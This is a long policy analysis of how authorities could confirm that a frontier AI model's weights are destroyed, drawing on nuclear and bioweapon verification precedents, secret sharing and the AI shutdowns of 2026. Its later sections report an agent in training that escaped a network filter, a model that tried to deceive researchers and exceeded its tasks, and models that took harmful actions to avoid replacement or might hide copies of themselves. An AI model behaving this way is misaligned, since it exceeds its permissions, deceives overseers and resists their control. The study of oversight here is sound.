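Broadbent and Islam found a way around the argument for data stored in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A qubit can store a 0 or a 1 in either of two ways, called bases. Someone who measures it in the basis used to write it reads the bit correctly. Someone who measures it in the other basis gets a random answer and destroys the stored value. The laws of physics also prevent anyone from copying an unknown qubit in order to try both. The scheme works roughly as follows:

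1. Alice writes random bits into a row of qubits, picking one of the two bases at random for each and keeping the choices secret.
2. She uses the bits written in basis A to scramble her message. The bits written in basis B serve as checks.
3. She sends Bob the qubits and the scrambled message.
4. To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit in basis B and sends Alice the results. This ruins the bits needed for unscrambling.
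5. Alice compares the results with her check bits. If they match, Bob can no longer recover the message, even if he later gets the key.

Bob can't cheat by measuring only the check qubits, because he doesn't know which they are. If he measured everything in basis A to save the message, he would get each check bit right only half the time. With 100 check bits, his chance of getting them all right would be about one in 10³⁰. Alice has to tolerate a few errors because real devices are noisy, but Broadbent and Islam prove that the scheme stays secure when she does. Their proof uses a version of the uncertainty principle. The better Bob can predict the check bits, the less he can know about the other bits.

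Quantum encryption with certified deletion doesn't help with a frontier model, because the operator has already had the weights in readable form. Broadbent and Islam note that the recipient of an encrypted message must not get the key until he has sent the measurement results that certify deletion. If he had both the key and the qubits, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still pass the test. An operator that trained a model had its weights in ordinary GPU memory from the first step and could have copied them at any time. Deleting a quantum-encrypted version later would not show that any such copies were gone.

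*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption and ordinary communication links, and describes a customer who uploads encrypted data to a quantum cloud server. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) discusses versions that would let a server compute on data without decrypting it. These schemes might one day let a developer check that a cloud provider had deleted the developer's data. Under a destruction order, though, the developer is usually the one suspected of keeping a copy, and it has the key.

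The method might suit a custodian that never had the key, such as a court keeping an encrypted checkpoint as evidence. Encrypting 2 TB of weights directly would take at least 16 trillion qubits, but conventional encryption could protect the weights, leaving only the 32-byte key to protect with qubits. The court would have to keep those qubits undisturbed for as long as it might need the evidence.

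### What a search that finds nothing is worth

An authority that can't prove that no copy is left can still estimate how likely a hidden copy is. Suppose it thinks, before searching, that there is a 10% chance that an operator has an undeclared copy. If it then carries out a search that would find such a copy 80% of the time, and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%.

Of 1,000 operators in this position, 100 would have a hidden copy, and the search would find 80 of those. It would find nothing at the other 920, 20 of which would still have a copy. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the chance of a hidden copy from 10% to 20 ÷ 920, or about 2.2%.

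This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the chance of a hidden copy before the search and d is the search's detection rate, the chance afterwards is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Detection rate | Chance of a copy after finding nothing, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

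The starting figure is a judgement about the operator's motives and opportunities, and reasonable people will disagree on it. The detection rate is mostly guesswork for something as small as a file, though it should be easier to estimate than the starting figure. It depends heavily on where a copy might be. Suppose a search of a data centre finds 95% of the copies on the premises, but half of all hidden copies are in somebody's home. The overall detection rate is then only 47.5%, and a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden copy from 10% to 5.5%. Repeating the same search could never bring that chance below 5.3%, because the search doesn't cover people's homes.

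A different kind of search helps more. If interviews with staff also had an 80% chance of exposing a copy, independently of the disk search, finding nothing either way would reduce the chance that a copy remains from 10% to 0.4%. Independence is a strong assumption, since an operator careful enough to hide a drive would probably also limit who knew about it.

An authority could measure part of the detection rate by having a separate team hide test files and counting how many the searchers find. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for model weights. If the searchers found 16 of 20 files, the true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would put the chance that a copy remains between about 4.7% and 0.7%. A determined operator might also hide files better than the test team did.

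*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an authority might consider 90% confidence sufficient. In the example above, the authority had 90% confidence before it searched, so a fixed threshold can be met without any evidence from inspections. The chance of a hidden copy also grows with the number of operators. If ten operators each have a 2.2% chance of having one, there is about a 20% chance that at least one does.

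### South Africa's uranium records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and most of a seventh. In February 1990 its president ordered their destruction, and by September 1991 staff had melted down the weapons' highly enriched uranium and returned it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that October, but did not reveal until March 1993 that it had built weapons.

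The IAEA had to establish whether the declared uranium was all there was. Its team compared what had gone into the enrichment plants with what had come out, as the agency's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) explains. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs, but does not create it, so whatever goes in must end up in the product, the waste or the plant itself. If 1,000 kg went in and the inspectors could account for only 950 kg, somebody might have hidden the other 50 kg.

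In 1992 the figures for the pilot plant, which had made the bomb material, did not add up. According to an earlier IAEA report, the team judged the operating records that South Africa first offered insufficient. It then examined many thousands of records, including those for periods when the plant was shut down, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. The gap shrank to within the normal uncertainty of such records. The team separately estimated how much the plant could have produced and concluded that this was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

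This check was possible partly by luck. South African staff had kept 15 years of operating records against the rules, according to a training transcript from PNNL, an American national laboratory. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, or how the first device was dismantled. South African History Online reports that some independent researchers still question whether the country disclosed all its highly enriched uranium.

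Weights are more like South Africa's weapon drawings than its uranium because they can be copied. Staff destroyed most of the classified documents in the week before the president's announcement, and the IAEA team later recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and photographs. The team had no equivalent of the uranium balance for documents, because photocopying a drawing leaves the original in the file. It relied on the country's cooperation, access to every site it asked to visit, and the lack of any sign of deception.

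The team also had to define "destruction". One of its tests was whether restoring an item would be faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. An authority could apply the same test to a destroyed model.

### Iraq's undocumented destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared some of them, and UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 22,000 filled chemical munitions. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many other weapons without inspectors present, and said that it had destroyed the related records as well. Its explanation, according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), was that these items would have complicated and prolonged the inspections. (UNMOVIC was the second of the two UN inspection bodies for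 Iraq.)

Iraq's secret destruction of weapons prolonged the inspections. Iraq revealed the destruction in March 1992 but then added, moved and removed pieces of destroyed weapons at some of the sites, according to an inspectors' report published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Some of Iraq's other accounts proved correct, so inspectors had to check each claim against whatever they could dig up.

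For example, Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents at one firing range. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) reports that inspectors had verified the remains of 24 before Iraq resumed digging in February 2003, and that the new excavation accounted for another 104. That left 29 bombs, or 18%, unconfirmed when the inspectors withdrew in March. UNMOVIC still had about 100 unresolved issues when an American-led coalition invaded that month.

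After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, had far more freedom than the UN inspectors. Senator Carl Levin put its effort at some 1,750 staff, 1,200 suspect sites and 15 months (Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005). It found no stockpiles. The *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, as it had said. But the group found a small number of old, abandoned munitions and could not examine Iraq's entire conventional stockpile. RFE/RL reported that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, believed no stocks remained but could not definitively answer every question about them.

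The destruction was thus largely real, but establishing that with reasonable confidence took 13 years and a war. UNMOVIC warned that when a government destroys its records, the resulting doubts may never be resolved. This is a reason for an AI destruction order to forbid the operator from erasing anything until inspectors arrive. An honest developer that wiped its disks before then would find it much harder to prove that it had kept no copies.

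Iraq's biological programme also shows why an authority should be cautious about assuming high detection rates. Inspectors followed intelligence tips to a number of sites, none of which had been involved, and the tips did not include three sites that had produced biological agents. Inspectors did visit one of the three, Al Hakam, in September 1991 and found it suspicious, but a laboratory detected no biological agents in their samples. Iraq admitted only in July 1995 that it had produced agents there in bulk, after inspectors had compared its imports of growth media (nutrients for culturing bacteria) with its declared needs. An authority that had treated the sampling as an 80% reliable test would have been far too confident in the clean result.

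Bacteria also pose much the same problem as weights, because a laboratory can grow large amounts from a single vial. Inspectors in Iraq therefore tried to trace the original seed stocks. Iraq had imported 103 vials of bacterial strains. It handed over 90 unopened but had used the other 13, and UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for every culture that someone might have grown from them.

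UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their programmes and invited inspectors in. It calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Iraq had made that task harder by lying early on, which gave inspectors good reason to doubt its later statements, including the true ones.

### The forgotten smallpox vials

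An operator can also give a false account without knowing it. A 1979 international agreement allowed only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, to keep smallpox virus. All others had to destroy their stocks or hand them over, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014).

On July 1, 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration scientist clearing out a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found 12 unclaimed cardboard boxes in the back corner. They held 327 sealed glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox. The agency's review dates the vials to between about 1946 and 1964, based on their labels (FDA, 2016). Later tests confirmed that the six contained smallpox virus (Bernard, *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*).

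Nobody knows who made the vials or how they got there. The building dates from 1968, so someone must have moved them in after they were made. The scientist had used the room since 1992 and remembered that it wasn't empty then. No single person was responsible for its contents, and the agency did not fully inventory its laboratories in 1980, when the world's smallpox stocks were being consolidated, or in 2003, when new rules on dangerous microbes took effect. The vials were found only because the laboratory was moving.

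For more than 30 years, an American official could have sworn in good faith, but wrongly, that the country's only smallpox virus was in the authorised laboratory. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by missing a copy on a drive in a storeroom or in a former employee's cloud account. The FDA's remedies would suit a developer too. It searched every storage area, including those where it expected to find nothing, put one named person in charge of each, and now requires departing scientists to hand over or destroy their materials.

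### Why weights are harder to account for than uranium

The IAEA's method worked in South Africa because hiding uranium leaves a gap in the accounts. A country that has made 100 kg and hides 10 kg has only 90 kg to show inspectors, but a developer that hides a copy of a 14 TB checkpoint can still show them the whole original. The amount of computing used in the training run shows what the developer could have trained, but it doesn't limit the number of copies the way a plant's maximum output limits the amount of uranium.

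Weights also lack a physical signature. A detector may pick up enriched uranium because it is radioactive, although shielding can hide it. A drive full of weights looks like any other drive, and if the weights are encrypted, even someone who reads it sees only what looks like random data. Weights, like datasets, also take up almost no space. Baker and colleagues consider AI chips easier to track than most other things a developer needs, because chips are specialised and fill large buildings, while datasets and algorithms take up very little room.

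Once outsiders have a model's weights, recalling every copy is hopeless, as Meta found with LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta offered this family of language models, with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to download the weights through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another as they download it, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests, but hobbyists soon had versions running on laptops. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

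At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model is only 130 GB. Suppose 1,000 people had downloaded it and each was independently 99% likely to delete it on request. The chance that all of them would delete it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an authority could treat it as certain that copies remain after a public leak.

Some features of weights help inspectors. An authority can safely keep a model's hashes and fingerprints indefinitely, whereas the IAEA wanted South Africa's remaining weapon drawings destroyed because they could help someone build a bomb. A hidden file is also useless until someone loads it onto suitable machines, which are easier to find than the file.

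### Undeclared sites and insiders

Baker and colleagues examine how governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. They divide the task into checking that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses could take place on declared machines, on extra machines hidden in a known data centre, or at a secret site. A violator would choose the route where it was least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part.

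For secret sites, they list satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections, but treat these as supplements that a violator could evade. Inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that was underwater, or well hidden and run with strict secrecy. Spreading training over many small sites would make the search harder still. These are also methods for finding buildings full of chips. Satellites and power meters would not help find a drive in a safe, because it uses no electricity and needs no cooling.

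People are the more promising source of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe using whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies, which have often alerted the IAEA to violations. All three could start with little new technology. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting many of the people who built or maintained the data centres.

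A government might watch its own AI researchers closely enough to stop them from contacting inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also offer rewards for reporting, and other countries could offer asylum. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what employees could disclose.

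Baker and colleagues are unsure how well this would work, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. That is a particular problem for copied files, because two people are enough to copy a checkpoint and lock the drive away. If each person has a 3% chance of reporting, the invented figure from the earlier example of a company's staff, a secret shared by two people has only about a 6% chance of coming out, while one shared by 287 is almost certain to. More people would have to know if the operator wanted to use the copy on a large scale, since that would take machines, power and staff to run them.

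Future violations may also have fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues point out that as AI takes over more of the engineering, a violator could manage with fewer people. They suggest requiring developers to train the AI systems that do this engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but whoever did the removal could report it too.

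## Whether an authority can confirm termination and not only suspension

An authority with inspectors on site can confirm that training is suspended by monitoring the cluster. Someone could still load a saved checkpoint later and resume training, so to confirm termination the authority also needs to know that no usable checkpoint exists anywhere. Searches can make this likely but almost never certain. For most runs, the authority could accurately report only that training has stopped, that nobody has resumed it on any monitored machine, and that resuming it has become harder, to a degree that depends on how the operator stopped it.

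### Five ways to stop a run

The table starts with the stop that is easiest to undo.

| Stop | Who could undo it | What an authority can confirm | How soon | How training could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training paused, checkpoints kept | The operator alone | The machines it watches are not training | Minutes to hours, with monitors in place | The operator reloads the latest checkpoint |
| Access blocked | The operator, normally with the government's consent | Outsiders cannot use the model | Minutes | Training may never have stopped |
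| Checkpoint sealed under shared keys | An agreed number of key holders | The sealed file is intact and the other declared copies are gone | Days or weeks | The key holders open the file, or someone uses an undeclared copy |
| Deletion certified by the operator | Nobody if the certificate is true, the operator if it is false | A named person has sworn to the deletion | 30 to 90 days under the FTC's orders | From a backup or a forgotten or hidden copy |
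| Deletion verified at declared sites | Whoever has an undeclared copy | The tested machines had no room for the model | Days or weeks | From an undeclared copy |

To confirm a pause, inspectors could read the power meters and job logs. Scher and colleagues propose giving them physical access to the chips so they can first determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. An idle cluster is easy to recognise, but one that has switched to other work is harder to judge, and the run could be continuing at an unmonitored site. A pause can also end quickly. The 800-billion-parameter model in Lockwood's study took a median of 3.6 minutes to save. If loading takes about as long, an operator could resume training within minutes of an inspection.

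An access block stops people from using a model. The authority can check the block from outside by trying to use the model, but training may continue while the block is in place. The block comes second in the table only because a company normally needs the government's consent to lift it, whereas the company can end its own pause at any time.

A certificate of deletion looks the same whether the run is over or could soon resume from a surviving copy. Testing the declared machines would show whether the erasure had failed or never happened, but it can come close to ruling out other copies only if the model has never left a guarded and monitored building. No outside authority appears to have supervised a frontier run that closely.

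### Sealing a checkpoint under shared keys

Sealing means encrypting a checkpoint and dividing the key among several parties, so that none can open it alone. The standard method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a second number at random, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. Each holder receives the line's height at one point: 11 at x = 1, 15 at x = 2 and 19 at x = 3. Two points fix a line, so any two holders can trace it back to x = 0 and read off the 7. One point fits every possible key, so a single holder learns nothing about it. Real systems replace ordinary numbers with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes it exactly true that a single holder learns nothing. To require three holders, the computer uses a curve with an x² term instead of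 a line.

The number of holders matters a good deal. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share during the storage period and a separate 5% chance of having it stolen, independently of the other holders.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can open the file | Chance that thieves get enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| Two holders, both needed | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| Five holders, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

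Two rival governments would probably each insist on a veto, which the five-holder arrangement doesn't guarantee. They could split the key into two parts, both needed to open the file, and each government could divide its part among several of its offices. A government could then lose one office's share without losing access to the file.

The mathematics of sealing a checkpoint is easier than ensuring that no other copy of the weights or the key survives. The operator had the weights in readable form before they were sealed, so sealing is useful only if the operator also erases every other copy. For each copy except the sealed one, an authority would need all the evidence that verified deletion requires. The operator also must not generate the key alone, because it could keep a duplicate. Instead, the parties could each contribute random numbers to a machine that all of them had inspected,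 let it encrypt the checkpoint and issue the key shares, and then destroy the machine.

Some developers already use parts of this arrangement internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework recommends encrypting unreleased weights and having several people approve sensitive actions. OpenAI also lists checkpoint encryption among the steps it took to secure GPT-6 Astra's development. These measures help against a thief or a rogue employee, but they can't stop a decision by the company itself unless some of the required approvers work for someone else.

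### The stops of 2026

Governments and developers stopped frontier models several times in 2026, but none went beyond the first two rows of the table.

The US Commerce Department's directive of June 12 ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic did not mention the weights in its statement, but it said it was working to restore access, so it evidently meant to keep them.

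The directive shows how quickly a government can take a model off the market. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, the lawyer Hengesbaugh expects that the directive relied partly on "deemed export" rules, which restrict what foreign nationals may access even inside the United States. If a destruction order came with the same restriction, it might shut out some of the engineers who knew where the copies were, making the order harder to carry out.

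The American government may also want to prevent companies from switching off some models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the directive, under which no company should be able to disable an AI system that national security staff depend on unless the government knows and approves. A developer ordered to destroy every copy might therefore be unable to destroy the government's own copies, such as the one at Los Alamos.

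OpenAI's pause in August was only a suspension. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, and other work on a model called Astra resumed piece by piece as engineers moved it to more secure machines. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI said nothing about deleting checkpoints, and had no reason to delete them because it planned to continue. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September.

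The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert. The company then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed training on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

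OpenAI treated the model involved differently. "We will not resume training this particular model," it wrote in its incident report. This is the closest that any of the year's events came to termination, but it is only the operator's statement of intent. The published accounts mention no deletion. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company planned a new run with better alignment training. How much of the old run is kept depends on where the new one starts. The agent was working on a research question when it escaped, which suggests it was in reinforcement learning, a stage that starts from a pre-trained model. If the new run starts from the same pre-trained weights, OpenAI has abandoned only the last stage of training and kept the results of most of the computing.

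In November OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop a run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site ifeng explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). A monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for output until Control Room is working again.

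Refusing requests doesn't delete the checkpoints, so the system makes suspension quicker but doesn't help achieve termination. It might not suspend every kind of training. Pre-training adjusts the weights on existing text without needing the model to generate anything, and neither account says that Control Room can stop it. An outside authority would also rely on OpenAI's own software for evidence that a job had stopped.

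The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September hardly counts as suspension, let alone termination. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization, according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. OpenAI dropped a release planned for October but does not appear to have said what would happen to the weights, and a company can keep training, testing or distilling a model it has decided not to sell.

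### What laws and draft treaties ask for

The laws and bills written for dangerous models also mostly provide for suspension. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, so a recall could send copies back to the developer and wouldn't require the developer to destroy those it already had. The Commission can also demand measures to reduce a serious systemic risk. Deletion could arguably be such a measure, though the Act doesn't name it.

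California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a very large model. The bill defined this as ceasing to train the model and to operate it or any derivatives under the developer's control. A developer could have met this definition while keeping every checkpoint on its disks. An earlier draft would also have let a court order a model's deletion, which goes further than any other proposal here.

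The American proposals of 2026 follow the same pattern. According to Stan, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the switch with the companies. In September, Newsom signed an executive order directing California officials to promote a kill switch for frontier models and test it regularly. Regular testing is sensible, given that OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days after the order was signed. But each test has to end with someone turning the model back on, so it can only show that the model can be suspended.

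The most ambitious text is MIRI's draft treaty, which aims to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles. They provide for supervised destruction of chips and can require a violator to give up its hardware, but the summary mentions no duty to destroy weights. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using today's AI systems, which would be impossible if everyone had to delete them.

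Another version of the training rules, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, would create new copies, because developers of monitored models would have to give the treaty's inspectors any checkpoint the inspectors requested, including the finished model. The inspectors could order a pause until they considered it safe to continue. A run found above the legal limit would have to halt and could resume only with their approval. Resuming after either kind of stop would require a surviving checkpoint. If the inspectors later decided that a model should not exist, they would first have to delete the copies in their own storage.

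### Controlling the machines instead

MIRI left weights out of the treaty and concentrated on hardware because it considers software considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Training a checkpoint further requires hardware, so an authority that controls the large clusters limits what anyone can do with any copy, including stolen copies and those it never found. It also limits rivals who never had the model. Deletion, by contrast, has to succeed for each copy separately. Chips are expensive, and most advanced ones depend on the same few companies, with Nvidia designing them and TSMC making them on machines from ASML.

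This plan's weakness is that a late checkpoint greatly reduces the number of chips needed to finish training. The treaty would not require registration of a cluster equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the full speed given in MIRI's definition, such a cluster performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

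| Starting point | Operations still needed | Time on an unregistered cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 years |
| Checkpoint at 90% of the run | 4 × 10²³ | 292 days |
| Checkpoint at 99% of the run | 4 × 10²² | 29 days |

The real times would be longer because training rarely reaches full speed and memory is an obstacle. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that clusters with more than 1,280 GB of fast GPU memory should also have to register. At 14 bytes per parameter, the training state of a trillion-parameter model would fill about eleven clusters at that limit. An operator could keep most of the state in ordinary memory, as Applied Compute does with Kimi K3, but moving it to and from the GPUs takes time.

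MIRI's reason for the new limit was that an evader might link thousands of small clusters over the internet and train a model from scratch. It estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of doing so and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. Someone involved in maintaining tens of thousands of sites would probably talk. That reasoning is convincing for a complete training run but much less so for the last 1% of one, which might need only a handful of sites. It doesn't apply to someone who just wants to use the model, because a 4-bit copy takes up 0.5 TB and would fit on a single unregistered cluster.

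Control of computing also has to last. MIRI's treaty lets a country leave with 12 months' notice. During that year, the other members could act to ensure that it doesn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the country would be obliged to cooperate. If it still had its chips and checkpoints when it left, it could immediately resume training from where it had stopped.

### What the delay is worth

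Without its checkpoints, the country would have to repeat the whole run, 90 days in the earlier example, on a cluster too large to hide easily. An authority could use that time to send inspectors or cut off the electricity. Verified deletion therefore complements chip controls by raising the computing a violator needs back to a level the authority can detect.

Deletion can be useful even if some copies survive. Nobody can steal a copy that an operator has erased, and a forgotten backup is more likely to turn up if inspectors search the storerooms. Once inspectors have tested the declared machines, anyone who wants to keep the model has to hide a copy deliberately and rely on accomplices, a risk that some would not take.

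An agreement to delete checkpoints rewards a government that secretly keeps its own. Suppose two rival governments each stop a training run at the same point. If both keep their checkpoints and the agreement collapses, they resume together and neither has gained. If both promise to delete and only one does, the cheater starts up to 90 days ahead. The more thoroughly the honest side deletes, the larger the cheater's lead. A cautious government might reasonably refuse to delete unless it was very confident in the inspections, and inspectors find that confidence hardest to provide for something as small as a file.

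Sealing the honest government's checkpoint could reduce the cheater's advantage. The key could be split into three shares, one for each government and one for a neutral body, and any two would open the file. If inspectors caught the other side training from a hidden copy, the honest government and the neutral body could open the file and cut the cheater's lead to days. Knowing this, the other side would have less reason to cheat. But the arrangement would work only if someone discovered the hidden copy and both governments trusted the neutral body not to side with their rival.

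Deletion could also make an authority complacent. A public ceremony with shredded drives and a signed certificate could persuade politicians that the problem was over and that they no longer needed to pay for chip inspections every year. If governments relaxed their control of computing because they believed that no copy remained, a single hidden checkpoint would be more dangerous than before the deletion.

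### Reasons to keep a sealed copy

Others would rather keep the checkpoint, because a model that has misbehaved is evidence. A hash or fingerprint can show which model a company trained, but only the weights let an investigator run it again and test whether it would repeat what it did. A court or regulator might want to know whether the behaviour of the agent that escaped on September 20 was a fluke or a consistent tendency, and the incident logs may not be enough to tell.

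Researchers also have a reason to keep the old model. OpenAI planned to improve its alignment training for the fresh run, and the obvious way to check the improvement is to run the same tests on the old and new models. Training another model to reproduce the old one's misbehavior would be expensive, might not work, and would create another dangerous model.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It cited the interests of users and researchers and the possibility that models have welfare. A preserved model could be run again if people later concluded that it mattered morally, which deletion would rule out. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but storing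 a few terabytes costs very little, so even a small chance that they do might justify keeping the weights.

Anthropic also gave a safety reason for preserving models. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement took harmful actions to avoid it. A model that expected an order to destroy every copy might have a motive to hide one, and in 2026 agents got out of the environments meant to contain them. A credible promise of preservation could weaken that motive. It is hard to say by how much, because a model might want to keep running or to pursue some other goal, and it could do neither while stored as a sealed file.

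The commitment conflicts with a destruction order less than it first appears to. It doesn't cover a run that Anthropic stops before releasing the model or putting it to significant use. If an order for a finished model permitted one sealed copy, Anthropic could keep the commitment and erase every other copy.

Even so, the K2 Team's restart suggests that the weights alone are enough to continue training, so any sealed checkpoint that can be opened for study can also be trained further. Each time researchers open the file, a machine holds readable weights in its memory, and the authority has to guard that machine and wipe it afterwards. The key holders can also change their minds. Two governments that sealed a model out of fear might unseal it a few years later because a third country had built something similar.

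That risk is greatest in the first years, when the old weights would still save someone a lot of computing. Investigators and safety researchers would also most want to examine the checkpoint during those years. An authority could limit the risk by keeping the checkpoint in a guarded building with no outside network, where visitors could study it and take out results but not weights. It would have to run that building for as long as the checkpoint was worth stealing.
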